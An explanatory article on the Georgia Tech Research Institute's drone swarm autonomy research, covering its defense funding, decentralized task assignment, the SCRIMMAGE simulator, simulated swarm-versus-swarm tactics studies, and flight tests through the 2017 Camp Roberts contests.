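# Drone swarm autonomy at the Georgia Tech Research Institute: simulations, flight tests and defense contracts

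## The institute and what an autonomous swarm is

The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) is a nonprofit organization within the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), a public university in Atlanta. It does applied research for government and industry, and most of its work is for the US military. One GTRI group writes software that lets unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), aircraft with no pilot on board, act together without a person steering each one. That work is best known for an experiment in February 2017, when a swarm running GTRI's software flew against one from the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California. GTRI also publishes SCRIMMAGE, an open-source simulator for large numbers of interacting robots.

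### GTRI and its contracting arm

Georgia legislators and university regents founded GTRI in 1934 as the State Engineering Experiment Station. It now has more than 20 field offices besides its Atlanta headquarters, according to GTRI. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists more than 3,000 staff, research faculty and students, and $964 million in new sponsored contracts for fiscal 2025. Revenue that year was $980 million, according to Georgia Tech's *Meet Tommer Ender*, a profile of the institute's then interim director. For fiscal 2026, Georgia Tech reports more than $1.53 billion in research awards across the university. About $491 million of that was outside GTRI, which leaves roughly $1.04 billion for the institute.

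The Defense Department funds nearly all of GTRI's research. GTRI's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) attributes 41% of the year's research to the Air Force, 27% to the Army, 9% to the Navy and 15% to other Defense Department offices. The main known sponsor of GTRI's swarm work is the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's research funder. The Navy's 9% of that year's $919 million comes to about $83 million for all of GTRI's Navy work, so ONR's swarm projects can only be a modest part of the institute's research. The 2025 report has items on poultry houses, lightning, radar and a card game about AI, but none on swarms.

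GTRI has been a University Affiliated Research Center since 1995. The Defense Department gives this status to university organizations whose engineering skills it wants to keep available over the long term. According to GTRI's *UARC* page, the department can fund such a center without holding a competition. A contract that GTRI received this way therefore shows that a sponsor wanted the work done, but is weak evidence that GTRI's technology was better than anyone else's.

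GTRI's name may also be missing from the notice, because the contractor is usually the Georgia Tech Applied Research Corporation (GTARC), a legally separate, tax-exempt corporation that dates from 1997. Georgia Tech says a separate corporation can hold research contracts that run for several years, while a state body has to close its budget every year. GTARC takes the contract, GTRI's staff do the work, and GTARC reimburses the university, keeping part of the overhead as a reserve for research. About 100 state universities have a similar arrangement.

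GTRI's swarm work belongs to the Robotics and Autonomous Systems Division, part of the Aerospace, Transportation & Advanced Systems Laboratory. GTRI's web page *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Division* describes the division's aim as putting "real robots in the real world" for the Defense Department and society at large. *Michael Heiges*, a Georgia Tech page of staff profiles, lists Heiges as the division's associate chief and the manager of several swarming UAV programs. Lonnie Parker heads its Collaborative Autonomy Branch, which covers vehicles at sea and in the air. Collaborative autonomy is the ability of several autonomous vehicles to divide and carry out a shared task.

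### What makes a group of drones a swarm

A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another, so that people command the group rather than steer each vehicle. In GTRI's *On their Own* (2016), the Georgia Tech engineer Magnus Egerstedt asks the reader to imagine standing among a million mosquito-sized robots and trying to direct them. Nobody could steer them one by one, so the person has to influence the flow of the whole group, more or less as a conductor guides an orchestra.

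News reports often use "swarm" for any large number of drones flying at once, so the word covers very different systems. Suppose twelve aircraft set out to photograph twelve strips of burned forest, and one loses its engine halfway.

If each aircraft follows a route someone loaded before takeoff, as in a typical drone light show, the other eleven finish their own strips and the twelfth strip is left uncovered. A planner did all the coordinating beforehand, even though the aircraft may look as if they are coordinating in flight.

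If one computer on the ground directs all twelve aircraft, it can detect the loss, work out which aircraft has enough battery life to cover the gap, and send new orders. This is called centralized control. It suits many jobs because a single computer with all the information can produce a plan without conflicts. But every aircraft depends on that computer and the radio link to it, so if either fails, the aircraft can't get a new plan.

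Under decentralized control, every aircraft carries the decision software. The eleven remaining aircraft exchange information, and one of them takes over the uncovered strip without help from the ground. GTRI builds its systems this way. Its article *Collaborative Weapons Work Together to Respond to Changing Conditions* (2021) describes an Air Force test of glide bombs that ran GTRI's software. In it, GTRI engineer Pete Crump says of the design, "It is completely decentralized, so everybody kind of does everything." According to the article, the design is meant to let the group complete its mission even after losing members.

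A spectator cannot tell these systems apart as long as nothing goes wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) flew 21 small aircraft in field experiments that included formation flight, and report in *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* that each aircraft made its own decisions. A film of the formation could not establish that, because aircraft following preset routes could look the same. The evidence has to come from the developers' account of where the software ran or, better, from a flight in which something failed.

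### Inside one swarm aircraft

The foam-winged Zephyrs of the 2017 experiment show how engineers divide tasks among the parts of a small swarm aircraft. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* lists the Zephyr's main parts.

The autopilot keeps the aircraft flying. It reads the motion sensors many times a second and moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, height and speed, or to reach a given point. It does not choose the point. The Zephyrs used an open-source autopilot.

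The mission computer, here a complete computer on a single circuit board, runs the autonomy software, which picks the aircraft's next action and gives the autopilot a destination. A Wi-Fi radio links the mission computer to the other aircraft and to the ground, so that each aircraft can share its position and next action. People at the ground station send only high-level commands, such as the order to engage. In 2017 a safety pilot also stood by to take over any aircraft that behaved unexpectedly.

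Keeping the autopilot and the mission computer separate makes flights safer and lets the same autonomy software move between aircraft. The Zephyrs' autopilots had fixed limits, including airspace boundaries, so a mistake in the experimental software should not have carried an aircraft off the range. GTRI's researchers normally flew a similar model, the Skywalker, and switched to NPS's Zephyrs for the experiment. Liu and colleagues also designed their system to work on different aircraft, using a standard hardware box and a set of matrices that adapt the control commands to each airframe.

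The separation is not perfect, though. When GTRI moved its software from powered aircraft to glide bombs, the engineers found that the software contained assumptions about powered flight. A gliding vehicle cannot hold a constant speed or height, and it is less able to change its path.

The Zephyrs had no onboard sensors for detecting other aircraft. GPS tracking gave each one the location of all the others, and Georgia Tech expected cameras, radars and other onboard sensors to take over that role later. Decisions were decentralized, but they depended on each aircraft reporting its own position, which a real enemy would not do.

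### Deciding which aircraft goes where

Some swarms need very little explicit decision-making. Georgia Tech's *Swarm Robotics* describes research modeled on insects and flocking birds, in which simple rules for how robots interact are enough to make a group move together in useful ways. Such rules can hold a flock in shape, but they are less helpful when particular aircraft have to reach particular places. The swarm then needs task assignment, a way to decide which vehicle takes which job.

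Two aircraft and two points are enough to show the difficulty. Aircraft A and B have to cover points 1 and 2, at these distances:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 1 km | 2 km |
| Aircraft B | 1.5 km | 4 km |

Suppose aircraft A is 1 km from point 1 and 2 km from point 2, while aircraft B is 1.5 km from point 1 and 4 km from point 2. If each aircraft heads for its nearest point, both go to point 1 and nobody covers point 2. Sending A to point 2 and B to point 1 covers both points with a total of 3.5 km of flying. Matching the closest pair first also covers both, but it sends A to point 1 and B to point 2, which raises the total to 5 km. The last aircraft also arrives later, after flying 4 km instead of 2.

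In the best plan, A goes to point 2 and B goes to point 1, even though A is closer to point 1. Going to point 2 instead of point 1 adds one kilometer to A's trip but would add two and a half to B's. Finding this plan requires B's distances as well as A's.

The number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft can pair up with ten points in 3,628,800 ways. Standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all, and a small onboard computer can run these algorithms for groups of this size. Real missions add conditions that the table leaves out. For the glide bombs, GTRI's software had to check that the chosen weapon had enough range left to reach its new target.

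Many working systems use the closest-first rule even though it can waste distance. The rule is quick and needs very little information. GTRI's 2016 article describes an experiment in which Georgia Tech, the University of Pennsylvania and the Army Research Laboratory used six ground robots and three aircraft to map a two-story building. In one of the search methods, some robots waited at the start, and whenever an active robot found a fork in its path, the closest waiting robot went to explore the other branch.

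### What agreement costs in communication

At least one computer needs all four distances to find the 3.5 km plan. With centralized control, each aircraft sends in its distances and receives an order, so ten aircraft need only about twenty messages. Without a central controller, the simplest method is for every aircraft to broadcast its distances to all the others and run the same calculation. If they all have the same numbers, they all get the same plan and don't need to negotiate.

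But each broadcast has to reach every other aircraft, which takes 90 successful deliveries per round for ten aircraft and 9,900 for a hundred. Slides from a 2022 National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference describe future robot teams of tens to hundreds or more. The aircraft also keep moving and the jobs keep changing, so the numbers they broadcast go out of date and the group has to repeat the exchange.

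The amount of data is small, only a hundred distances for ten aircraft and ten points. Lost and late messages are the bigger problem. Suppose B's broadcast never reaches A. A's computer has only its own distances, so it picks point 1. B has both sets of distances, calculates the best joint plan, and also heads for point 1. Point 2 is uncovered again, even though both aircraft ran correct software.

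Designers can reduce the traffic in several ways, each with a drawback. In one, aircraft communicate only with their neighbors and keep exchanging information until the group converges. The University of Michigan's *Multi-Robot Systems & Swarms* describes this as the core of its research. Each aircraft has fewer links to maintain, but information spreads slowly. In a line of ten aircraft, it takes nine hops to get from one end to the other.

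The aircraft can also bid for jobs in an auction. If each job goes to the closest bidder, the auction can reproduce the 5 km plan. If the jobs have prices, A and B both bid for point 1 and its price rises. Once the price passes the equivalent of 1 km, A does better by taking point 2, while B would have kept bidding up to 2.5 km. The auction ends at the 3.5 km plan without anyone collecting the full table, though it may take several rounds of bids.

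*Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue design that combines an auction without a central arbiter and a shared task list. Each group of aircraft keeps its own copy of the list, in a data format that lets the copies merge whenever messages get through. Two groups may briefly pursue the same job while their copies differ, but a broken link does not stop the whole swarm. Jobs from the human operator take priority over jobs the swarm finds for itself.

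### Why armed forces want swarms

The military case for swarms starts with price, because a force can send many cheap aircraft and afford to lose some. *Counter-Swarm* (2015), a summary of an op-ed from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists greater range, persistence, mass and speed among the benefits. Most of these come from numbers, and aircraft on preset routes could provide a good part of them. Tolerance of losses depends more on autonomy, because the surviving aircraft have to take over the work of those lost. GTRI's Charles Pippin made this point about civilian jobs such as watching wildfires, citing the flexibility of several planes "if one aircraft fails or is diverted". Autonomy also reduces the need for pilots, who would otherwise limit how many drones a force could fly. In its brochure *Collaborative Autonomy*, Space Dynamics Laboratory,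 another defense research laboratory, offers to minimize the dependence on operators and, in some cases, eliminate it. The last reason is defensive. CNAS warned that enemy swarms might matter more than American ones, because the underlying technology is commercial and other forces may be quicker to adopt it. Don Davis, who headed GTRI's robotics division in 2017, gave a similar reason for the experiment with NPS, telling Georgia Tech that using one autonomous swarm to engage another was a critical area of defense research.

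## Simulation: the SCRIMMAGE software and tests of swarm tactics

GTRI tests new swarm tactics in three steps, which Pippin described to Georgia Tech in 2017. Engineers first try a tactic in a simulator, which at the time ran 30 times faster than real time. If the tactic looks promising, they move to hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the flight computer runs the same software it will run in the air while a simulation replaces the aircraft and its surroundings. They then fly the tactic on a test range.

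The fast simulator shows whether a tactic is effective when everything works as intended. Hardware-in-the-loop runs can show that the software is too slow for the aircraft's small computer, or that two programs misread each other's messages. Only flight tests show how the swarm handles real wind, radio interference and failed launches.

Researchers learn most of what they know about tactics in the simulator, mainly because luck plays such a large part in any single fight. The 2017 swarm experiment had three sorties. After three fights, the standard error on a tactic's win rate is about 29 percentage points, so researchers learn almost nothing about whether it beats another tactic more than half the time. After 400 fights, the standard error is 2.5 points. At 30 times real time, a simulated 20-minute fight takes 40 seconds, and one computer can run 400 of them in under five hours.

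In Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017), GTRI's Kevin DeMarco said that one reason to run simulations faster than real time is that machine learning needs even more fights. Davis added that simulation often led the group to ideas it would have missed by relying on human experience. But extra runs only reduce the effect of luck. If the simulated weapons are too accurate, the results of 400 fights will be precise but won't show how well a tactic would work with real weapons.

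### How SCRIMMAGE works

GTRI's public simulator for this work is SCRIMMAGE (Simulating Collaborative Robots in a Massive Multi-Agent Game Environment). DeMarco led its development. It was modeled on Stage, an older simulator that could handle many robots efficiently and let researchers plug in their own control code. Stage is two-dimensional and therefore poorly suited to aircraft, so GTRI built a three-dimensional simulator around the same plugin idea.

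A plugin is a piece of code that a user can swap without touching the rest of the program. GTRI's *Core Plugins* lists six types:

| Plugin type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Decides what the vehicle should do next | An auction in which vehicles bid for tasks |
| Controller | Turns that decision into commands | Holding a speed, height and heading |
| Motion model | Works out how the vehicle moves | A simple aircraft, a car or a quadrotor |
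| Sensor | Determines what the vehicle can detect | Positions of nearby vehicles, with random errors added |
| Entity interaction | Handles contact between vehicles | Removing two aircraft that collide |
| Metrics | Keeps score | Counting collisions for each team |

The autonomy and controller are separated in much the same way as the mission computer and autopilot on the Zephyr. A researcher can test one autonomy plugin on several simulated airframes, or give two teams the same airframe and different autonomy.

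According to GTRI, SCRIMMAGE can simulate hundreds of aircraft on an ordinary laptop with simple motion models, or tens with detailed ones. Larger jobs can run on a computer cluster. Scripts can repeat a scenario many times while varying chosen settings over a range, with the graphics turned off if desired. Each scenario is a text file, so users can change the number of aircraft or their starting positions without rebuilding the program.

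SCRIMMAGE also connects to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of tools for linking the programs that run a robot. This lets a ROS program written for a real robot control a simulated one, which should make it easier to move from simulator to hardware. GTRI still labels several of the ROS plugins experimental.

The code is open source under the GNU Lesser General Public License. The project's front page, GTRI's *SCRIMMAGE Multi-Agent Simulator*, mentions studies of task assignment, game theory, new controllers and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Student teams from the service academies used SCRIMMAGE in 2017. *Past, Present, and Future of Swarm Robotics* (2021), written outside GTRI, includes it in a survey of simulators and notes that it handles ground and water robots as well as aircraft.

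The public version of SCRIMMAGE looks dated in 2026. GTRI's installation instructions stop at Ubuntu 20.04, a version of Linux from 2020, and the developers no longer support macOS. GTRI may well have newer code that it does not publish, but an outside researcher starting today would need to do some work to get SCRIMMAGE running. There are also newer alternatives. *GAMMS* (Patil, Malegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source simulator, developed at the University of Southern California and the University of California San Diego, for contests between teams.

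### How much should numbers matter?

The most detailed public study of swarm tactics in SCRIMMAGE is Laura Strickland's Georgia Tech dissertation, *Coordinating Team Tactics for Swarm-vs.-Swarm Adversarial Games* (2022). Strickland joined GTRI as a research assistant and based much of the dissertation on its projects. Pippin was on her committee. She interprets the simulated fights using two formulas from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who wrote about air warfare during the First World War. A journal version of her research followed in 2024.

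Lanchester's linear law describes fighting with swords or spears. Each fighter can engage only one opponent at a time, so the larger side's extra fighters have to wait. If both sides are equally good, they lose fighters one for one, so a fight of ten against eight ends with two survivors.

The square law applies when everyone can aim at any opponent from a distance. Each side then loses members at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting. If B and R are the numbers of blue and red aircraft, and k is how quickly one aircraft destroys opponents:

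dR/dt = −k_B × B

dB/dt = −k_R × R

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the square law, where the zeros mark starting numbers:

k_B × (B₀² − B²) = k_R × (R₀² − R²)

If both sides are equally effective, the two k's cancel. If ten blue aircraft fight eight red ones until no red aircraft is left, then B² = 100 − 64 = 36, so six blue aircraft survive. Blue, the larger side, does better than under the linear law because its extra aircraft shoot from the start and because each loss weakens red's fire.

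The 2017 experiment also had ten aircraft against eight, after two aircraft had trouble at launch. With those numbers, the larger side could finish with anywhere from two to six survivors, depending on how many aircraft can shoot at once.

Under the square law, a side also loses fewer aircraft if it fights the enemy in separate groups. If the eight red aircraft arrive in two groups of four, blue has about 9.2 aircraft left after the first group and 8.2 after the second, compared with six if it had fought all eight at once. Under the linear law, splitting up makes no difference. Strickland applies this idea to small parts of a large fight, where a few aircraft may outnumber their immediate opponents even if the teams are the same size.

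### Coordinated pairs against a simple rule

Strickland first compared two scripted tactics. Under the greedy tactic, each aircraft goes after the nearest enemy it can detect and ignores its teammates. Under the coordinated tactic, adapted from those of human fighter pilots, aircraft work in pairs, and one partner tries to get a shot while the enemy is busy with the other. A central program assigns the pairs, so this tactic is not fully decentralized.

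The teams had identical aircraft and started at opposite ends of a 10 km by 10 km area. Strickland varied the size of the teams and the quality of their weapons. Within 100 meters, a shot's chance of destroying its target was e^(−x/β), where x is the distance in meters and β is the weapon's quality. Beyond 100 meters, shots could not hit. At 50 meters, the worst weapon (β = 50) destroyed its target 37% of the time and the best (β = 1000) did so 95% of the time. Strickland ran 500 fights for each combination of team size, tactics and weapons.

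A team's score was the average of two fractions: the share of its own aircraft that survived and the share of enemy aircraft it destroyed. If two identical teams fight, the average score has to be 0.50. That makes it easy to read the results for coordinated pairs against greedy teams of the same size with the same weapons:

| Aircraft on each side | Pairs' score, both teams with the worst weapons | Pairs' score, both teams with the best weapons |
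|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Coordination helped in small fights if the weapons were good. With ten aircraft on each side, it gave no advantage even with the best weapons. With the worst weapons it was a serious handicap, and only 12% of the paired aircraft survived, compared with 41% of their opponents. Against poorly armed opponents, a greedy team of ten outscored a paired team of ten at every weapon quality Strickland tested.

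The reason is mainly lack of space. A pair needs room and time to set up its shot, and in a crowded fight another enemy usually interferes before it can shoot. A poor weapon makes this worse because the pair often misses the one good shot it set up. The greedy aircraft can keep shooting because they don't need a teammate to be in the right place.

To keep the comparison fair, Strickland did not let paired aircraft fly faster than greedy ones, which probably made the pairs look worse than they had to. In early versions without this limit, the pairs did better because they could get away from a crowd and set up again. So the result is about these two tactics at equal speed, and doesn't show that coordination in general fails in large swarms.

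Strickland also tested two aircraft against as many as ten. Tactics and weapon quality mattered less as the odds got worse. With the best weapons on both sides, two aircraft scored 0.10 against ten, whichever tactic they used.

These lopsided fights offer a rough check on Lanchester's laws, although Strickland did not use them this way. Ten aircraft fighting two should lose about 0.2 aircraft under the square law and two under the linear law while destroying both opponents. In the simulation they lost 1.6 on average, much closer to the linear law. This is plausible for aircraft whose guns point straight ahead, because most of the ten cannot aim at the same two targets at once. If the same holds for more even fights, ten against eight would end with fewer survivors than the six predicted by the square law.

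### Learning when to switch tactics

Each tactic did well in different conditions, so Strickland then trained a neural network to switch between them. Every tenth of a second, each aircraft could chase the nearest enemy, pair up with a particular teammate, or turn at a rate set by the network. The network took two maps at a time as input, one centered on the aircraft and one on a possible partner, each showing the positions and movements of everything nearby. Because the input stayed the same size however many aircraft there were, the same network could control teams of any size.

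Training took 1,000 fights, with two or four aircraft on each side, against one of the two scripted tactics. At the end of each fight, the team received one point for each of its surviving aircraft if it had destroyed all its opponents. Otherwise, it lost one point for each enemy left. Strickland had also tried rewarding survival and destruction equally, but that mostly taught the aircraft to run away.

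The trained teams beat both scripted tactics in tests with 2 to 64 aircraft on each side. At 64 against 64, networks trained against the greedy tactic in fights of two or four a side scored 0.63 and 0.62 against it, and networks trained against the paired tactic scored 0.68 and 0.67 against that one. Against 64 greedy aircraft, the trained teams destroyed almost every opponent but lost more than 70% of their own aircraft.

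How much of this came from learning is less clear. Strickland also tested an untrained network, whose choices were more or less random, and it beat the greedy tactic too:

| Aircraft on each side | Untrained network against greedy team | Network trained in two-a-side fights against greedy team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

With eight aircraft on each side, nearly all of the advantage was present before any training, and the reward did not clearly rise during training. Switching tactics seems to be useful in itself, perhaps because it stops the whole team from aiming at the same few enemies, which is roughly Strickland's explanation. The aircraft switched tactics so often that they rarely finished a coordinated attack. Strickland did not record which tactic the aircraft chose at each moment, so it is hard to say what the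 network learned, but suggests doing so in future work.

### What the simulation left out

Strickland acknowledges that the simulation is simplified. One hit anywhere destroys an aircraft, shots arrive instantly, and friendly fire does no harm. Aircraft all fly at the same height and can pass through each other. Their sensors give exact positions, their messages always arrive, and they train against opponents whose tactics are known and fixed. A real enemy could change tactics between fights or send decoys, which the network cannot distinguish from armed aircraft.

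Strickland's largest tests put 128 simulated aircraft at the same height in one square kilometer, where real aircraft would collide repeatedly. Aircraft using the greedy tactic tend to bunch up as they close in on the same enemy, and Strickland expects they would need collision avoidance to stay competitive. The tactic's good results at ten against ten may therefore be partly due to the absence of collisions in the tests. SCRIMMAGE has collision plugins, so a researcher could test this without new software.

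Communication is another weak point. Each aircraft's map has five layers of 256 by 256 squares, or about 330,000 numbers, and the aircraft share these maps ten times a second. Strickland doubts that small, cheap drones could always send that much, and suggests sending short messages about what each aircraft detects. She also tested networks with much smaller maps, covering 200 meters on each side instead of a kilometer. Most did about as well as before, though the scripted tactics they switched between could still find targets a kilometer away.

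### Newer models from other institutions

Researchers outside GTRI published several simulation studies in 2026 on the same questions about numbers, tactics and simplified models.

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, looked for formulas that predict how large a swarm has to be. They work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and at NPS, which was GTRI's partner in 2017. In one scenario, a defending swarm tries to stop an attacking swarm from reaching a valuable target. The number of defenders needed rose in proportion to the number of attackers, but only with about the 0.6 power of the attackers' relative rate of fire, so doubling that rate raised the number needed by about half.

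Lanchester's square law would give a power of 0.5 here and the linear law a power of 1, so these swarms came fairly close to the square law. Strickland's lopsided fights came closer to the linear law. Weapons may explain the difference, since Clark and colleagues' aircraft can shoot in any direction. If so, the value of two extra aircraft depends on the kind of weapon they carry.

Small differences in behavior also affected the outcome. In an example with 40 identical aircraft on each side, the attackers won because they steered around the defenders, who did not try to avoid them. Clark and colleagues stress that their formulas describe the models, and that whether the formulas hold for real hardware is a separate question.

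*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, compares ways to plan a defense. The usual approach finds the best response to a fixed prediction of what the intruders will do, while Allen's method assumes that the intruders are also choosing their best moves. Against intruders that could maneuver evasively, Allen's method raised the share of successful defenses from 94.6% to 96.8%. Allen puts the probability that the new method is better in this scenario at 99.9%, but that figure accounts only for chance variation in the simulation. The simulated intruders did not react to the defenders and were always slower than them.

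*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reasonable-looking simplification can produce badly flawed plans. The team, from NPS, the University of Texas at San Antonio and the University of California, Santa Cruz, had a computer search for the best paths for defenders facing attackers that try to keep their distance. To save computing time, one version of the model tracked each defender's chance of being alive but never removed any defenders from the simulation. The search then found plans in which defenders that were almost certainly dead kept driving attackers away, an effect the paper calls "ghost herding".

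The error made the defense look much stronger than it was, so estimates of the number of defenders needed were too low. Reducing a defender's influence as its chance of survival fell largely fixed the problem, as did removing the defender once that chance dropped below 50%. Hardware-in-the-loop testing would not necessarily catch such a mistake, because the flight software could run correctly inside a simulation that contained the same error.

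## Flight tests: from three aircraft to swarm against swarm

Public accounts of GTRI's cooperative flights run from 2010 to 2017. In that time the number of aircraft flying at once rose from two to 60. In the largest flights, however, students from the military academies chose the tactics, and GTRI mainly built the aircraft and helped the students fly them.

### Small formations at Fort Benning

GTRI did its early flying at Fort Benning, an Army post in Georgia, because federal aviation rules kept it from flying several unmanned aircraft at once anywhere else. In a 2010 demonstration there, two small aircraft and a full-size self-driving car completed a mission without human interaction.

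GTRI ran a longer series of tests at the post in June 2013. Duke (2013), in *Battle Lab, Georgia Tech test UAS technology*, describes two abilities the aircraft demonstrated. Once one aircraft was the leader, the others arranged themselves in formation around it without human input. The group could also decide which aircraft should visit each checkpoint on a list, a simple case of task assignment. The aircraft sent messages directly to one another, not through a ground station, so one soldier could look after several aircraft.

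That last point mattered most to the Army. Harry Lubin, who ran experiments for the post's Maneuver Battle Lab, said that every unmanned system in use took soldiers away from their units to control it. He cared more about the algorithms than the aircraft, which GTRI had built from off-the-shelf airframes and autopilots plus a mission computer. After about three years of work, Pippin called the project research in progress and said the team was there to find the weak links. Duke's article gives no figures for how well the aircraft divided up the checkpoints, so it is evidence that the software ran on real aircraft but not that it made good choices.

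A formation flight with three aircraft followed. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *GTRI Successfully Commands Multiple UAVs to Perform Autonomous Formation Flight* (2014), quarter-scale Piper Cubs with eight-foot wingspans flew figure eights at the same height, about 50 meters apart. They also flew in circles. The leader broadcast its position several times a second, and each follower used it to calculate its own position, 15 or 30 degrees around the circle from the leader. The follower's mission computer sent its autopilot the commands to get there. If neighbors on the circle were 50 meters apart, its radius was about 190 meters.

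This tested radio links and flight control more than decision-making. Each follower did its own calculations, but both depended on the leader's messages. If the leader had crashed, the followers would have had nothing to follow until the software or a person picked a new leader. Pippin also mentioned that it was difficult to launch several planes quickly, which became much harder with thirty.

### Thirty aircraft in May 2016

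In May 2016 GTRI launched a swarm of 30 aircraft for LOCUST, an Office of Naval Research program on low-cost swarms. *Thirty X-8's swarm for the Office of Naval Research* (Mortimer, 2016) identifies them as Skywalker X8s, GTRI's usual model. GTRI had built 65 of them for the program. According to the drone news site UAS Vision, the Navy and GTRI directed the flight together.

The launch system had ten compressed-air launchers that could fire at one-second intervals. UAS Vision describes a Navy video of a swarm test in which nine aircraft take off in nine seconds. With ten launchers, launching 30 aircraft takes three rounds, so the total time also depends on how fast the crew can reload.

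Rapid launching matters because small electric aircraft have limited battery life. If a crew needs a minute for each aircraft, the first of 30 has been flying for 29 minutes when the last one takes off. The Office of Naval Research had also planned a 2016 launch of 30 aircraft from a ship, which has much less room for crews and equipment than an airfield.

NPS had flown 50 aircraft in one swarm in August 2015, and in October 2016 the Defense Department released 103 much smaller drones from three fighter jets, so GTRI's 30 was not a record. Public accounts of GTRI's flight mostly describe the launch, with little about what the aircraft did together afterwards. The flight is therefore good evidence that GTRI could get a swarm airborne, but weaker evidence about the autonomy software.

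### Ten against eight at Camp Roberts

GTRI and NPS had worked together on collaborative autonomy since 2015. The project summary *A Swarm vs. Swarm Autonomous Systems Grand Challenge Competition* (Buettner, 2017) describes a national tournament that NPS wanted to hold. Two teams of 50 aircraft would fight for control of the air while defending a valuable ground asset, attacking the other team's, or both. The tournament was meant to find affordable ways to counter swarm attacks, since using expensive defenses against cheap drones is unsustainable.

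The contest of February 9, 2017 was much smaller. It took place at Camp Roberts, a California National Guard base with restricted airspace, during a dry spell in a very wet winter. Ryan Fitzgerald, a Navy technology official, told an engineering symposium a week later that NPS had planned on 50 drones in each swarm but cut the number because bad weather was approaching. Each team launched ten Zephyrs, but two of the 20 had technical trouble at launch, leaving ten against eight. Georgia Tech does not say which team had eight.

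All the aircraft were physically identical, so any difference in how they fought had to come from the software, the number of aircraft on each side or luck. The two institutions each developed their own decision software, collaboration methods and communications software.

The Naval Postgraduate School gives the fullest description of the day. Its student-designed catapult launched each aircraft at 35 miles per hour, and the motor started once the aircraft was clear. The swarms met in a "battle cube", a column of air with a boundary between the two sides. Tim Chung, who had earlier helped set up the school's swarm laboratory, was there for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. He said the aircraft chose as leader whichever was best placed to engage, and kept reassessing their places in the hierarchy. Each aircraft received, over Wi-Fi,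 a three-dimensional picture of the fight.

The foam aircraft carried no weapons. They tried to get behind their opponents, as in a dogfight, and a computer on the ground determined when an aircraft would have been in a position to attack. NPS had developed referee software for such contests that could simulate sensors for both swarms, keep score and enforce the rules. It left collision avoidance to the aircraft, and GTRI's software included that function.

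People gave only high-level commands during the flights, but they could change the software between flights. Four GTRI researchers were at Camp Roberts and three support staff were in Georgia. DeMarco said the field team could email new code to Georgia, where the support staff checked it on GTRI's high-performance computers and sent it back to be loaded onto the aircraft. This makes sensible use of a few hours of good weather, but it also makes the sorties harder to compare, since a team may not have flown the same software each time.

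Georgia Tech wrote in its article that the event "may have been" the first aerial encounter of its kind, and Davis added "as far as I know" to a similar statement. NPS called the dogfight "never-before-achieved" without qualification. The cautious wording is easier to defend, because a military or company could have flown a similar test without announcing it.

### Who won?

According to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, Fitzgerald said the NPS swarm was declared the winner. Ray Buettner, the NPS professor behind the tournament plan, said NPS won one match, tied one and lost one. Georgia Tech did not name a winner.

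Both statements could be true if someone added up the hits from all three sorties, but neither man described such a tally. Buettner's version is more believable because he was at Camp Roberts, gave a result for each match, and had an obvious reason to announce a victory for his own school if there had been one. Fitzgerald was also less precise about the aircraft, saying there were ten in each swarm without mentioning the two that could not compete.

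Who was right matters little for judging tactics. Georgia Tech says the teams flew three sorties to compare different algorithms, so there may have been only one trial of each pairing. Three fights would be too few to rank tactics even if both teams had flown the same software in all of them. Two aircraft were also missing, and a tie means something different for a team of eight than for a team of ten. The public accounts don't show which team had which number.

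The experiment was more useful as a test of the whole system. Kevin Jones, who ran launch and recovery for NPS, said an important lesson was that outside teams could write swarm behaviors, load them into compatible software and fly them in a mock fight. Buettner said the swarms had produced the data the researchers needed and that the hard work of analyzing it was just beginning.

GTRI researchers published some analysis of live contests in a 2018 conference paper by Strickland, Day, DeMarco, Squires and Pippin on using one swarm to stop another. The paper combines many simulated fights with live flights of up to ten aircraft a side. Its abstract describes the methods but gives no results from the live flights. In later simulation work, Strickland cited the paper as one of the sources for the greedy tactic of chasing the nearest enemy.

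### The Service Academies Swarm Challenge

NPS had been preparing a second event in parallel, also at Camp Roberts. In April 2017, DARPA held a tournament there for the Army, Navy and Air Force academies. More than 40 students took part. GTRI, NPS and the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command supported the event.

GTRI had started building aircraft for it in August 2016 and made 144 in all, a mix of Zephyrs and quadcopters. It also built seven launchers to an NPS design. GTRI staff visited each academy twice to coach the students, and shared SCRIMMAGE so the students could try out tactics before flying.

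The game was a version of capture the flag in a space 500 meters on each side. A team could have 25 aircraft competing at a time, with five more in reserve, in each of two 30-minute rounds. It scored points for simulated shots that hit opposing aircraft and for landing on the other team's flag, a large inflatable target. It also earned points for launching many aircraft quickly and keeping them in the air. DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) gives the results of all three matches:

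| Match | Score | Fixed-wing aircraft and quadcopters | Hits on aircraft | Landings on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force against Army | 58 to 30 | 10 and 10 against 15 and 5 | 13 to 6 | 0 to 1 |
| Navy against Army | 70 to 37 | 11 and 9 against 17 and 8 | 16 to 8 | 5 to 3 |
| Navy against Air Force | 86 to 81 | 20 and 10 against 18 and 12 | 19 to 18 | 6 to 4 |

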